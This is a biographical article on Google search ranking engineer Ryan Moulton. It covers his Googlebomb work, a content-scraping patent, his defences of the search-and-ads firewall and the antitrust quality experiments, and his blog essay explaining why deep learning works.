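# Ryan Moulton: Google search engineer and writer on AI

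## His career at Google

Ryan Moulton is a software engineer who joined Google in July 2006 and has worked there on search ranking, the ordering of results for a query. In May 2025, the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable reported that he had worked on rankings for more than 18 years. Outside Google, he is known for his blog, Ryan Moulton's Articles, and for his comments as "moultano" on X, Bluesky and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

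Readers of writing on AI are most likely to come across Moulton through his blog. In *Why Deep Learning Works Even Though It Shouldn't*, he tried to explain why neural networks keep improving as they get bigger. *The Many Ways that Digital Minds Can Know*, a later essay, is about what language models know. When he posted the second essay to the forum The Motte, one reader was surprised to find him there and called the deep learning essay "a classic". In *A more interesting upside of AI*, the scholar Ted Underwood cited Moulton for the view that a future run by superintelligent machines makes an unappealing story. Moulton came to these subjects from outside AI research, and he describes himself in the deep learning essay as "not an expert".

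### What a ranking engineer does

For most queries, a search engine finds far more matching pages than anyone will read, so it orders them by a score it computes for each page from many ranking signals. A ranking signal is a measured property of a page, a site or a query, such as how many other pages link to a page or whether its title contains the words of the query. A ranking engineer thinks up new signals, or new ways of combining existing ones, and then has to show that the change improves the results.

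In a Hacker News comment of October 2013, Moulton described how Google evaluates a proposed change to search. econman (2013) copied the comment to WebmasterWorld, a forum for people who run websites, in *Fate of small sites in Google's SERPs* (search engine results pages). The engineer first collects statistics on the change. Some come from ordinary users, such as which results they click and how often they press "next page", which tends to mean that the first page did not have what they wanted. Others are scores that paid raters give to search results with and without the change. An analyst then writes a report on the findings and points out anything worrying. The analyst has a different reporting chain from the ranking engineers, so that the engineers do not judge their own work.

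The report goes to a weekly launch meeting, where the people who lead ranking review the metrics, along with the complexity and running cost the change would add, and decide whether to launch it for all users. They may reject a change that improves the results if the improvement is small and the change would be hard to maintain. According to Moulton, the metrics do not include revenue because a rule called the search and ads firewall keeps advertising figures from the people who rank results.

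His essays are mostly about language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Such a network is a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers run it on a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the parameters slightly to make the prediction more accurate. They repeat this an enormous number of times. OpenAI's GPT-3, a well-known example, has 175 billion parameters, according to Moulton. After training, the model can compose its own text, whereas a traditional search engine finds and ranks pages that other people wrote.

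### Googlebombs

The start date of July 2006 comes from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2013), a report of one of his forum comments. Its writer only believed that Moulton worked in search. The date is consistent with what Moulton wrote in March 2012, that he had worked in search at Google for over five years, which means he was there by early 2007.

The earliest dated record of his work is *A quick word about Googlebombs*, a post on Google's Webmaster Central blog from 25 January 2007 about a prank known as the Googlebomb. Search engines treat a link's clickable words as a description of the linked page. If enough people link to one page with the same phrase, the engine treats that page as relevant to the phrase, even if the phrase appears nowhere on it. Moulton and Carattini (2007) explained that the trick very rarely works on common queries. It needs a phrase that no page is really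 about, so that the target has no relevant pages to compete with. One of the earliest examples was "talentless hack".

Google changed its analysis of how pages link to one another. After the change, a search for many of these phrases would typically bring up articles and discussions about the prank instead of its victim. The post does not explain how the new algorithm tells a prank from a page that many people honestly describe in the same words. According to the post, there were fewer than a hundred well-known Googlebombs, and Google had not treated them as a high priority. It acted because more and more people were assuming that the results were Google's own opinion, or that someone at Google had written them in by hand.

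With so few cases, editing the results by hand would presumably have been quick. Moulton and Carattini explained that the engineers preferred an algorithm because it can handle far more data than a person can and often works across many languages. They did not spell out a further reason, which is that hand edits would have made the public's suspicion true.

According to its first line, the post was "co-written with" Moulton and Kendra Carattini, which implies a third writer. *Googlebombs Away* (Bryant, 2007) identified that writer the next day as Matt Cutts, the Google engineer who was for years the company's main voice to website owners. In *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact*, on his own blog, Cutts thanked "Ryan and Kendra" for putting in "a little 20% time", Google's custom of letting engineers spend about a fifth of their hours on projects outside their main job. The Googlebomb fix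 was therefore a side project, which Moulton worked on about six months after joining the company. His main job in those months is not documented.

The fix was not permanent, and in January 2008 a search for "failure" was again returning a White House page. Cutts explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* that Google had recently re-run its algorithm for detecting Googlebombs, that this run had not flagged the phrase, and that Google sticks with the output of each run. Links and the way Google collects them change over time, so a run can miss a prank that an earlier one caught. It is unknown whether Moulton had any part in these later runs.

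### Ranking work in 2012 and 2013

By 2012 Moulton was clearly working on search ranking. That March, someone on Hacker News accused Google of letting money influence its search results, and Moulton replied angrily. Whitey (2012) reposted his reply on WebmasterWorld in *Googler*. Moulton claimed to know every ranking signal and most of the details of how Google used them, every metric for evaluating ranking, and nearly everyone who worked on it. He also said he had seen "a decent fraction" of the launch decisions. Search Engine Roundtable (2012) included the reply in its weekly roundup.

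There is only his word for this, and it is a big claim. It is also a more limited one than it may sound. In the same WebmasterWorld thread a member with the name tedster guessed that not even Amit Singhal, then the head of Google's search, could tell exactly how the signals would combine for a given query at a given moment. Someone can know every ingredient of a ranking system, and most of the recipe, without being able to predict what it will put first. (Tedster also recalled that defusing the worst Googlebombs was one of Moulton's first projects as a search engineer. The dates bear that out.)

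In June 2013, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Engineer Defends SEO On Hacker News* (2013) reported that Moulton had worked at Google since 2006. Its writer thought he was on the search team but was still not sure. Moulton confirmed it that October, in the comment that econman copied, by describing himself as one of the people who make changes to Google's rankings.

### The scraping patent

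US patent 8,909,628, *Detecting content scraping*, is the most detailed technical document with his name on it. It was filed on 2 November 2012 and issued on 9 December 2014. Patent Leaderboard, a site that counts patents by inventor, lists the inventors as Ryan H. Moulton, Chung Tin Kwok and Zhihuan Qiu. It places Moulton at Google in Mountain View, California, and has no other patent under his name. This is almost certainly the same man, because the name, employer and field all match and the filing falls in the year of his outburst about ranking signals. However, none of these sources explicitly connects the inventor to moultano.

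Scraping means copying text from someone else's site to publish it on another. A search engine that finds the same text on two sites has to determine which published it first. The inventors rely on the search engine's own records of when its crawler, the program that visits web pages and collects their contents, first found the text. Dates printed on the pages are unreliable because a copier can print any date.

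The method starts by taking n-grams, which are short runs of n consecutive words, from the pages of a site. In the inventors' description, n ranges from one to ten. Longer runs work better, since thousands of unrelated pages will share a given pair of words but few will share a given six in a row. The system can take every run on a page or only a sample. The sample can be random, such as five four-word runs from each page, or systematic, in which case the system turns each run into a number with a fixed formula, called a hash, and keeps the runs with the ten highest numbers. Identical text always gives identical numbers, so an original page and its exact copy yield the same sample, which makes sites easier to compare.

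Next the system looks up each sampled run in a stored record of word sequences, which lists the addresses where the crawler found each sequence and the dates it found them. The system treats the site with the earliest date as the origin, and the other sites normally get no credit for the run. For example, if the crawler found a run on site A on 5 January, on site B on 10 January and on site C on 15 January, the system treats A as the origin.

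Then it adds up the results for the whole site. Let *T* be the number of runs sampled from all the site's pages and *F* the number that originated there. The site originality score is, in its simplest form,

*F* / *T*

The inventors give the example of a site with three pages, where the crawler first found five, three and four of the sampled runs, so *F* is 12. If the sample was ten runs from each page, *T* is 30 and the score is 0.4. The inventors allow for multiplying the ratio by a constant, adding a constant, or both, which changes the scale of the score but not the order of the sites. The score is then one term in the calculation that ranks each page. Because every page on a site shares the same score, an original article would rank lower on a site full of copied text.

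The earliest-date rule would penalize some innocent sites if applied literally, and much of the patent deals with exceptions. One is a site that moves to a new address. All its text would look copied, because the crawler first saw it at the old address. So if a run of words has disappeared from every site that had it earlier, the new site inherits the credit. For example, the crawler finds the phrase "lazy red dog" on site A on 3 January, on site B on 15 January and on a third site on 18 January. If A and B have both dropped the phrase, the third site inherits the credit. If only A has dropped it, B does. When the system works from samples, it may wrongly conclude that a phrase has gone because the latest sample didn't include it. For these cases, the inventors suggest giving partial credit, such as 0.3 or 0.6 of a run.

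In another exception, the later site can also get credit if the two sites' dates for the same run are close together, for example within a day. This matters because the dates record when a page was crawled, not when it was published. If a crawler visits a busy copying site every hour and a small original one every week, it may record the copy first. A one-day allowance helps the small site only if the crawler reaches it within a day of recording the copy, and it also benefits a copier who works fast. The inheritance rule has a similar weakness, because a copier inherits credit for the original site's words if that site shuts down. These problems affect marginal cases, and a score averaged over many pages can tolerate a fair number of errors. The patent does not show whether Google ever used the score to rank results.

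The method is counting and division applied to a very large record, with no machine learning. Google brought neural networks into its ranking during Moulton's time there, so he may well have worked with them. But in the comments about his job that the trade press picked up, he writes about signals, metrics, experiments and launches, and does not mention building or training a neural network. His reputation for explaining deep learning comes from his blog, not from any documented project at Google.

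### From 2019 to his present role

In July 2019, in an argument over whether Google's results had a political slant, he wrote, "I work at Google on ranking algorithms for Search." Search Engine Roundtable reported the comment and said he had worked at the company for more than 13 years. He added that he was aware of everything that controls how web pages rank, a slightly stronger claim than in 2012, when he said he knew "most of the details." Again, he is the only source for this claim.

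He was still working on Google search at the start of 2021. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Team Launched Changes That Negatively Impacted Revenue Substantially* (2021) reported that he had worked at Google for almost 15 years and quoted him on ranking changes he had helped launch, versions of which were still in use. An undated copy of his Hacker News profile, under the name moultano, lists a Google work address and describes his job as trying to make people's search results "not suck".

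The latest dated account of his job is from May 2025, when he objected on X to how an antitrust case against Google had used evidence from ranking experiments. He wrote that he worked in search and had set up the experiments, and Search Engine Roundtable described him as an engineer on the ranking algorithms. None of these reports gives him a more senior title than software engineer or search engineer, so his seniority is hard to judge. His Bluesky profile contains only the word "Algorithmist" and doesn't name an employer. Whether he still works at Google in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

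## What he has said about how Google ranks results

Moulton has made nearly all of his public comments about ranking in reply to people who thought Google was doing it badly or dishonestly. His comments are therefore defensive, but most of them also include an objection.

### Quality and usefulness

In September 2013, programmers on Hacker News complained that Google ranked w3schools too highly. W3schools offers short, simple tutorials on building web pages. Its critics preferred MDN, the reference documentation published by the browser maker Mozilla, which is more accurate but harder for beginners to follow. In a reply reported by Search Engine Roundtable, Moulton said that MDN might well have better information and still not be more useful to everyone. He wrote that Google tries to balance popularity against quality because a better page doesn't help people who won't click on it.

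His example was the query "pinched nerve ibuprofen". The top two results at the time came from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, and Yahoo Answers, a site where anyone could answer questions. Physicians wrote the Mayo Clinic page, and Moulton thought almost anyone would call it the higher-quality result. But finding the answer there meant reading a lot of text and being comfortable with phrases like "nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs". He wrote, linking to a medical paper, that half of people can't read well enough to understand their own prescription labels. The Yahoo answer came from a user called auntcookie84. Moulton had no idea who she was or whether she was right, but he had no trouble reading what she wrote. He added that the most accurate answer might be in a recent academic paper, but that ranking it first wouldn't help many people.

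Search Engine Roundtable's writer objected that this seemed to contradict what Google had been telling website owners since Panda, its 2011 change to demote low-quality sites. The writer suggested that they should aim to be accurate and detailed, instead of partly accurate and useful.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital page is right 98% of the time but only 40 of every 100 searchers understand it. About 39 of them leave with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. If the amateur's page is right 75% of the time and 95 in 100 understand it, 71 leave with a correct answer and 24 with a wrong one. The amateur's page gives 32 more people a correct answer and 23 more a wrong one, so the hospital page is the better result if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That seems likely for a question about a drug, but it is much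 less clear for one about web page code. Moulton's argument is therefore stronger for w3schools than for the medical example he chose to illustrate it.

Insofar as Moulton answered the charge of rewarding inaccuracy, he said that ranking "isn't entirely one or the other". His own example supports this, because he listed the Mayo Clinic first and Yahoo Answers second. A searcher who gave up on the Mayo Clinic page had an easier one just below it.

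In October 2023 Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, described the same balance with a different emphasis when he testified in the government's antitrust case against the company (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). He said that page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks". When Google demotes clickbait, people still go looking for it, so a good change looks like a loss in an experiment on live users. For that reason Google's most important measure of search quality relies on human ratings of whether results are relevant and come from reliable sources.

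Google uses both kinds of evidence to rank results. Notes from a call about its search system, released by the Department of Justice, list a signal called Q*, which measures a page's quality, and another called Navboost, which measures how often users click on a page for a given query. Moulton was right that a page can't help people who don't open it, but Nayak's point was that opening it may not help them either. Moulton's worry about literacy may still have some merit. Google's raters have to learn a 160-page guideline and pass a test on it, so they presumably read much better than the people he had in mind.

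### The search and ads firewall

Moulton's most frequent claim is that revenue plays no part in ranking. In an angry reply in March 2012, he said "with no caveats" that Google doesn't base ranking decisions on revenue statistics. He repeated this in the October 2013 comment that econman copied. In 2012 remarks quoted in Whitey's thread, he wrote that results are bad because the system is "too stupid" to find the right ones.

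By January 2021 he was describing the firewall as a technical barrier as well as a rule, saying that access controls keep revenue numbers from the ranking team. Someone pointed out that Google keeps its code in one shared repository, where any team can see how the others' systems work. Moulton answered that ranking engineers can't tell from the code how an experiment affected revenue, and that they would have no incentive to use the figure if they worked it out.

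Another commenter then argued that Google would almost certainly reverse any search change that hurt its earnings, even if users liked it. "This is completely false," Moulton replied. He said he had helped launch "ranking changes that negatively impacted revenue substantially". Search Engine Roundtable reported that he learned of the revenue loss only months later, by word of mouth and in vague terms such as "ads had to scramble". He said that versions of the changes were still in use, and that nobody had considered revenue projections when deciding on the launch or the later versions.

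This is the best evidence he has offered, because the ranking team's decision conflicted with the company's short-term interest. But he knew the size of the loss only from office gossip, and if the firewall works as he says, he could hardly have learned it any other way. He also didn't name the changes, so outsiders can't check what happened to them.

WebmasterWorld members discussing his 2012 comment had already raised most of the objections. One, mrguy, asked what else anyone expected a Google employee to say while regulators were investigating the company. Another member, tedster, replied that Moulton could have said nothing, and that the comment read like a hurt person's outburst rather than corporate spin. As independent support for Moulton's comment, tedster said that Panda had cut Google's income from AdSense, the program that places its ads on other people's sites, and that the AdSense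 team had felt blindsided. A third member, Sgt_Kickaxe, remembered Google's profits soaring after Panda. Both could be right, since AdSense is only part of Google's income, but neither gave figures.

A second group of members believed Moulton but thought he had answered the wrong question. Someone other than the ranking engineers decides how many ads go above the ordinary results and how much room to give Google's own products, such as maps and flight search. So a search page can become more commercial without the ranking engineers changing the order of the results. Moulton's claims don't cover these decisions, and he has said little about them.

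A member called londrum asked whether Google would keep Panda if it improved the results but halved the company's profits. Tedster answered that Google bases ranking changes on user data, and that satisfied users tend to go with healthy finances. That covers a change that drives users away, which would show up in the launch metrics, but not results so good that people stop clicking on ads. Moulton's own example may have been a mild case of this, and Google kept that change. How large a loss Google would tolerate is unknown, and a ranking engineer probably wouldn't make a decision that big.

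The antitrust trial produced evidence about people higher up at Google. Early in 2019 the company declared an internal alarm, a "code yellow for Search revenue", a phrase the Department of Justice quoted in its closing slides. According to Gizmodo, the alarm lasted seven weeks and arose from fears that search would miss its quarterly revenue goals. Ben Gomes, then head of search, complained to colleagues that they were "getting too involved with ads". In emails from May 2019 that Google had to disclose for the trial (Google, 2023), Jerry Dischler, who worked on ads, asked what "will get us the queries back", and a colleague proposed going through a list of options before deciding whether to roll a change back.

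The plaintiffs also argued that Google weighs investment in search quality against the likely return in revenue or queries. Their filing, excerpted in HackerNoon's *Google’s Contracts Reduce Investment And Innovation Among Market Participants* (2024), quotes an internal document in which Google's finance staff estimated how much a small gain in quality would add to yearly revenue.

None of this contradicts what Moulton said about launch decisions, because deciding how much to spend on ranking is different from deciding whether to launch a particular change. But it does contradict his broader claim, made in May 2025, that "people in search don't even see revenue numbers". Gomes, who ran search, knew that revenue was falling short. The evidence suggests that the firewall applied to the ranking engineers but not to the head of search.

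### Measuring search quality

In posts on 11 and 12 May 2025, Moulton said that he had now twice seen his work "cited prominently in a major lawsuit against Google", and that the experience had not given him much faith in the courts. He didn't name either lawsuit.

He was responding to an article that Search Engine Roundtable's report of the posts doesn't identify. Near Media's *Is Google’s engagement-hacking masking stalled growth?* presents a common version of the view he was disputing, that Google gains by making people search again because more searches give it more chances to show ads. Moulton wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse and more when they are better, and said he had personally measured this.

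A task is something a person wants to find out or get done, and it may take several searches. Suppose someone brings Google ten tasks a week and needs an average of 1.5 searches for each, which makes 15 searches. If Google's results get worse and each task takes two searches, the total rises to 20 in the first week, which would look like a success in a short experiment. Over the following months, the person learns that searching is a chore and brings only seven tasks a week. That makes 14 searches, fewer than before the results got worse.

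Moulton recommended a paper on measuring these effects and highlighted its point that short-term and long-term usage can be anti-correlated. He also told a questioner that extra searches and extra time spent on the same task are a drawback, and that Google tries to count them as one. Gomes had raised a related objection inside Google in 2019 to using the total number of queries as a goal.

#### The study behind the dispute

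In his August 2024 ruling against Google in the search antitrust case, Judge Amit Mehta cited a 2020 study in which the company examined the effect of degrading its own results. Mehta took it to show that Google could make search significantly worse without losing revenue. Economists treat the power to raise prices without losing customers as a sign of monopoly, and he reasoned that the power to lower quality without losing customers is also a sign.

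Moulton probably worked on this study, though that is an inference. He said that he had set up the experiments, and he posted a slide he had worked on that showed "enormous user growth from ranking improvements". Nayak had testified about a slide deck, exhibit UPX1082, which described experiments connecting improvements in search quality to growth in search usage. Both the subject and the use of Wikipedia as a yardstick match. But Google had run at least one other such study, from 2016, which was the basis for the finance estimate in the plaintiffs' filing. The list of posted exhibits in the Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2023) skips from UPX1077 to UPX1083, so the public can't look up who wrote the deck.

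Nayak explained the measure to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Google calls it information satisfaction, or IS, and scores it from 0 to 100. About 16,000 raters around the world judge how well results match a sample of queries. Google combines their judgments into a score for each query and then into one for the whole sample. To make the scale easier to understand, Google said that removing Wikipedia from the index completely would lower the score by roughly half a point. Oard (2023), an expert witness for the government, put the gap between Google and Microsoft's Bing at about 3.9 points, plus or minus 0.3, in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*.

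The deck dealt with a loss of one point, or about two Wikipedias. The published transcript omits how much usage fell as a result. Moulton's exchanges on X suggest it was around 1%, because he agreed with someone that the judge seemed to have concluded that "1% is basically zero". Moulton thought the judge had mistaken big numbers for small ones.

#### His objections

Moulton's first complaint was about Wikipedia. To his knowledge, nobody ever ran an experiment that removed it. The comparison between IS points and losing Wikipedia was meant to give a feel for what the human ratings measure. Google never observed millions of people searching for Wikipedia articles, failing to find them and carrying on regardless. A one-point drop in IS could equally come from slightly worse results across a vast number of queries, and Nayak testified that users don't consciously notice such changes. He found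 it remarkable that they still search more when results improve.

Google did run a real removal experiment, but on European news results. Liu (2025), in *Our experiment on the value of European news content*, reported that the company hid these results from 1% of users in eight EU countries. Usage fell by 0.8% and ad revenue didn't change. Google described this as people visiting "only slightly less often". That is awkward for Moulton, because if Google treats 0.8% as slight when arguing about what it owes publishers, a judge can reasonably treat 1% as slight too.

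His second complaint was that the Justice Department had divided user growth by quality gains to argue that ranking didn't matter much. He joked that the ranking team had advertised its work as being like adding a couple of Wikipedias to the web and as causing significant user growth, and the department had taken the ratio of the two claims. As a made-up example, suppose a few years of work raised quality by four points, equivalent to eight Wikipedias, and usage by 4%. That is a great many people for a product as large as Google search, but it is only half a percent growth per Wikipedia. The ratio would be even smaller if the team described the same gain in quality more generously.

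The third complaint was statistical. Both quantities are "extremely noisy", Moulton wrote, so the correlation between them understates the real effect and partly reflects "how well are we able to measure it". This is a standard problem. Suppose a researcher plots the change in usage against the change in measured quality for many experiments and draws the best straight line. Random error in the quality scores spreads the points out sideways, which flattens the line. If *V* is the variance of the true changes in quality and *N* the variance of the noise in measuring them, then

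measured slope = true slope × *V* / (*V* + *N*)

If the noise variance is three times the true variance, the fraction is 1/4, so a real effect of 4% of usage per point would show up as 1%. Noise in the usage figures makes the slope less certain and weakens the correlation, but it doesn't flatten the slope on average.

The direction of Moulton's argument is right, but he gave no figures for the noise, so its size is an open question. Oard's margin of 0.3 points gives a rough idea, if Google's experiments were about as precise and the margin is treated as one standard deviation. For ordinary launches that change quality by about a tenth of a point, noise of that size would cut the slope to about a tenth of its true value. For deliberate degradations of about a point, it would reduce the slope by only about a tenth. The study seems to have included degradations that large, in which case the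 noise may not have mattered much.

He also said that Google runs experiments because it is obsessed with improving the product, and he called it "Kafka-esque" to use them as evidence that Google has no incentive to improve it. The finance estimate supports him, because if even a tenth of a point of IS was worth extra revenue every year, Google had a reason to care about quality.

But the judge was asking about competition. Moulton found that people search less when results get worse, which doesn't mean they take their searches to Bing. Normally, a company that lets its product get worse risks losing customers to a rival. If Google could lose two Wikipedias' worth of quality and only about 1% of its usage, that does suggest its rivals put little pressure on it, however hard its engineers were trying. The phrase "without losing revenue" is harder to defend if it means no loss at all, since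 1% of Google's search revenue is a very large sum. The deck also warned that the straight-line relationship held only over the range tested. Nayak said that much worse results might drive away far more people than the line predicts.

Moulton wrote that because of the firewall, he learned only about metrics unrelated to money, "despite being the person who set up the experiments". He could dispute how the court read the experiments' effect on usage, but he had no figures to dispute what it said about revenue.

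People have said for 20 years that Google is getting worse. Moulton attributed most of this to rising expectations, though he granted "substantial truth to individual complaints". He also blamed the decline of the internet, where he said the market for writing content "has basically disappeared".

#### Where the case stands

Winning the argument about Wikipedia would not by itself have cleared Google, because the quality study was only one part of the case. Mehta also relied on Google's share of the search market, which was around 90%, and on how hard it is for rivals to enter. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* on the wording of the final judgment describes the violation as illegally maintaining monopolies in search and in search text ads through exclusive distribution agreements.

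The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on remedies in its *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025. According to the Wikipedia article *United States v. Google LLC (2020)*, Google did not have to sell Chrome or Android, but it may no longer include search in exclusive contracts and must share some of its data with competitors. Both sides had appealed by February 2026.

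## His essays on deep learning and AI-made images

Moulton published *Why Deep Learning Works Even Though It Shouldn't* on his blog in October 2020, after 14 years at Google. He had noticed that experts in a field share intuitions that outsiders never hear, because they are hard to prove with the rigor the literature demands and so never appear there. Since he had "no need of rigor to post on the internet", he wrote down the intuitions about deep learning that he had picked up as a non-expert. He expected to get things wrong, and said he had already updated the essay after feedback from readers.

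He was writing partly for statisticians, who in his experience gave up on deep learning because by their standards "none of it can possibly work". A model with more parameters than data points can memorize the data, including its errors, and then do badly on new data. He wanted to explain why neural networks nevertheless kept improving as they got bigger and deeper, even with the same amount of data or less. He told readers who found this obvious to skip to his suggestions for research, because he thought typical papers ignored things that most researchers believe.

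His complaint about unwritten intuitions was fair and remained so for years. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and 12 other researchers in the field gave almost the same reason for writing. They wanted to state clearly some intuitions that had been "percolating inside the theory community for a while".

### Loss and gradient descent

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The standard method is gradient descent. It works out how the loss would change if each parameter went up slightly, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

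new parameters = old parameters − *η* × gradient

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and the learning rate, *η*, sets the step size. For example, a toy network might have one parameter *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0 the slope is −6, so with *η* = 0.1 the next value of *w* is 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, which takes *w* to 1.08, and the steps keep shrinking as *w* approaches 3.

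Researchers picture the loss as a landscape, where each location is a setting of the parameters and its height is the loss. The toy landscape is a single bowl, but a real network's is far more complicated. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it could in principle stop in a shallow hollow, or local minimum, even when much better settings exist elsewhere.

### Starting close to a good setting

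Moulton first argued that a random starting point is already close to a good one. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term for each parameter. When a sum has many independent terms, the high and low ones largely cancel, and the total lands close to its average. Suppose a computer draws every coordinate of two points from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In *d* dimensions, their squared distance averages 2*d* with a standard deviation of 2√(2*d*), so its relative spread is

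√(2/*d*)

That is about 14% for 100 dimensions, about 0.14% for a million, and about 0.0003% for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Moulton concluded that all settings are about equally far apart and that there are "no bad places to start". He assumed that the random starting values are about the right size, that many good settings exist, and that the good settings are distributed roughly like the starting values.

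But distances can be equal and still long. In a million dimensions the two random points are about 1,414 apart, and a random start is as far from any particular good setting as from a useless one. Having many good settings barely helps if they are isolated points, since even the nearest of a billion would be less than half a percent closer than average.

It helps much more if the good settings form continuous families. Suppose a setting is good whenever its million parameters meet 10,000 independent linear conditions. Then the start has to move in only 10,000 directions, and the distance falls to about 141. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) describes wide networks this way. Once a network has more neurons than its task needs, the settings with zero loss join into whole subspaces. In a very wide network, almost any random start is close to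 one of them.

So Moulton's conclusion holds for very wide networks, though his argument about distances is not enough to establish it. Whether training moves the parameters only a short distance is less clear. Theorists distinguish "lazy" training, in which the parameters barely move while the loss falls, from "rich" training, in which they move a lot and the network develops new internal features. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a 200-neuron network learns to imitate a three-neuron one. The weights hardly moved when they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, but grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons when they multiplied it by 0.1. Moulton's short jump fits lazy training, but most tasks require the network to learn features.

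The experiment also shows how much depends on his condition that the starting values are about the right size. According to the blogger Beren's *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023), engineers meet this condition by scaling the initial values to the network's width and depth, normalizing the numbers at every layer and capping unusually large gradients.

### Walls in many dimensions

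Moulton argues that large neural networks are unlikely to get stuck in local minima. "In 4 dimensions, you can walk through walls," he wrote, and GPT-3 has 175 billion dimensions. A network is stuck only if its loss rises in every direction, and if the landscape has any randomness, at least one direction will almost certainly lead down.

Beren later quantified the same idea. If each direction independently curves upward with probability *p*, the chance that all *d* of them do is *p*^*d*. With *p* = 1/2, that is about one in a thousand for ten directions and one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Nearly every flat spot would then be a saddle, which curves up in some directions and down in others, so a small nudge would start the parameters moving downhill.

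The argument's weak point is its assumption that the curvatures are independent. Beren called the model extremely oversimplified but thought the chance that a flat spot curves upward in every direction must still fall as the number of directions grows, unless the curvatures are perfectly correlated. But it need not fall to zero. If all the curvatures always turned upward together at one flat spot in ten, the chance would never drop below 10%, however many directions there were.

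A commenter on *LDL 2 nonconvex optimization*, a LessWrong post with a similar argument, had a more basic objection. Gradient descent is a method for finding local minima, so ending up in one doesn't depend on picking an unlucky random point. The commenter also pointed out that it is easy to construct functions whose local minima multiply as dimensions are added. For example, a function can be the sum of separate curves, one for each parameter, each with a deep dip and a shallow one. With 100 parameters, it has about 10³⁰ local minima, and only one is the best. The commenter allowed that the functions in deep learning might have some special property that rules this out, but complained that the post didn't describe one.

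Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner describe such a property, building on a result that Fukumizu and Amari published in 2000. When a small network is stuck at a local minimum, one of its neurons, with output weight *a*, can be replaced by two copies that respond to the input identically and have output weights *γa* and (1 − *γ*)*a*. The copies add up to the original, so the bigger network computes the same thing and the slope of its loss is still zero. But the copies can now move apart, and usually some way of separating them lowers the loss, which makes the old minimum a saddle. In their demonstration, a three-neuron network got stuck while learning to imitate a four-neuron one. When they split one of its neurons at the start and trained it again, it slowed down near the old minimum, then escaped and matched the target.

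*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) supports Moulton's picture but gives a different reason for it. The paper covers high-dimensional networks that learn to imitate a target network. Networks with exactly as many neurons as the target had bad local minima, but with one more neuron, nearly all runs reached zero loss. The extra directions help because they come from spare neurons, and a large number of directions isn't enough by itself. In the bad minima, some neurons pointed the wrong way, and the others had shifted to compensate, which canceled the slopes that would have turned the misdirected neurons around. Moulton's argument leaves out this kind of coordination between parameters.

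Even where a way out exists, training may be slow to take it. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) studies simplified networks in which extra neurons only moderately sped up the escape from an early plateau where a great many directions were flat.

Moulton compared the walls in a big model to individual protons seen by God, but one steep direction among billions can limit how large a step training can take. If the loss along one direction is ½*hx*², each step of gradient descent multiplies *x* by 1 − *ηh*. When the curvature *h* is greater than 2/*η*, every step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. Simon and colleagues report that when each step uses all the training data, the steepest curvature typically climbs to about 2/*η* and stays near it.

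### Whether there is an optimum at all

Moulton went further, writing that "it's implausible that an optimum exists". He made exceptions for losses with a finite minimum value, such as squared error, and for regularization, which penalizes large parameters. Otherwise, he wrote, "all real models diverge", meaning their parameters would grow forever.

Someone quoted this passage in answer to a LessWrong question, *Why does gradient descent always work on neural networks*, and readers objected. One argued that the number of possible settings is finite, so one must be at least as good as all the others. That is true on a computer, which stores each number to limited precision, but Moulton was presumably treating the parameters as real numbers.

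Another reader pointed out that cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, can't go below zero. For each word it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. A network usually reaches *p* = 1 only if some of its internal values are infinite. In the simplest case, with one parameter *w*, the loss is ln(1 + *e*^−*w*). It falls from 0.31 at *w* = 1 to 0.0067 at *w* = 5 and 0.000045 at *w* = 10, but never reaches zero. Moulton's wording blurred the difference between having a lower limit and reaching it, but he was right about networks that can fit their training data perfectly.

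Squared error turns out not to be a safe exception. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained small networks with it and found that many runs entered long channels where the loss kept falling extremely slowly. In a channel, two neurons develop nearly identical input weights and huge output weights of opposite sign. If *σ* is the function each neuron applies to its input, the pair computes something close to

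[*σ*(*z* + *ε*) − *σ*(*z* − *ε*)] / 2*ε*

As *ε* shrinks, this approaches the slope of *σ* at *z*. The slope is useful to the network, but the pair can match it exactly only with infinite weights. The researchers hypothesize that the channels lead to minima at infinity. A channel looks like an ordinary flat minimum unless it is inspected carefully.

Other runs in the same experiments settled at finite minima with similar losses, so "all real models diverge" is too strong. Regularization is also common. Beren lists weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters toward zero, among the standard tricks for keeping training stable. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters to the cross-entropy loss guarantees that some finite setting of the parameters is best. The person who asked the LessWrong question suggested that a network only has to find a good enough answer, so the issue may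 not matter much in practice.

### Lottery tickets and bigger models

Moulton told readers who found his essay "irritatingly hand wavy" to read instead about the lottery ticket hypothesis, which he considered the closest thing to a formal theory. In 2019 Frankle and Carbin removed most of the connections from trained networks, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained them again. These smaller networks, which they called winning tickets, could match the accuracy of the full network. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that big networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets.

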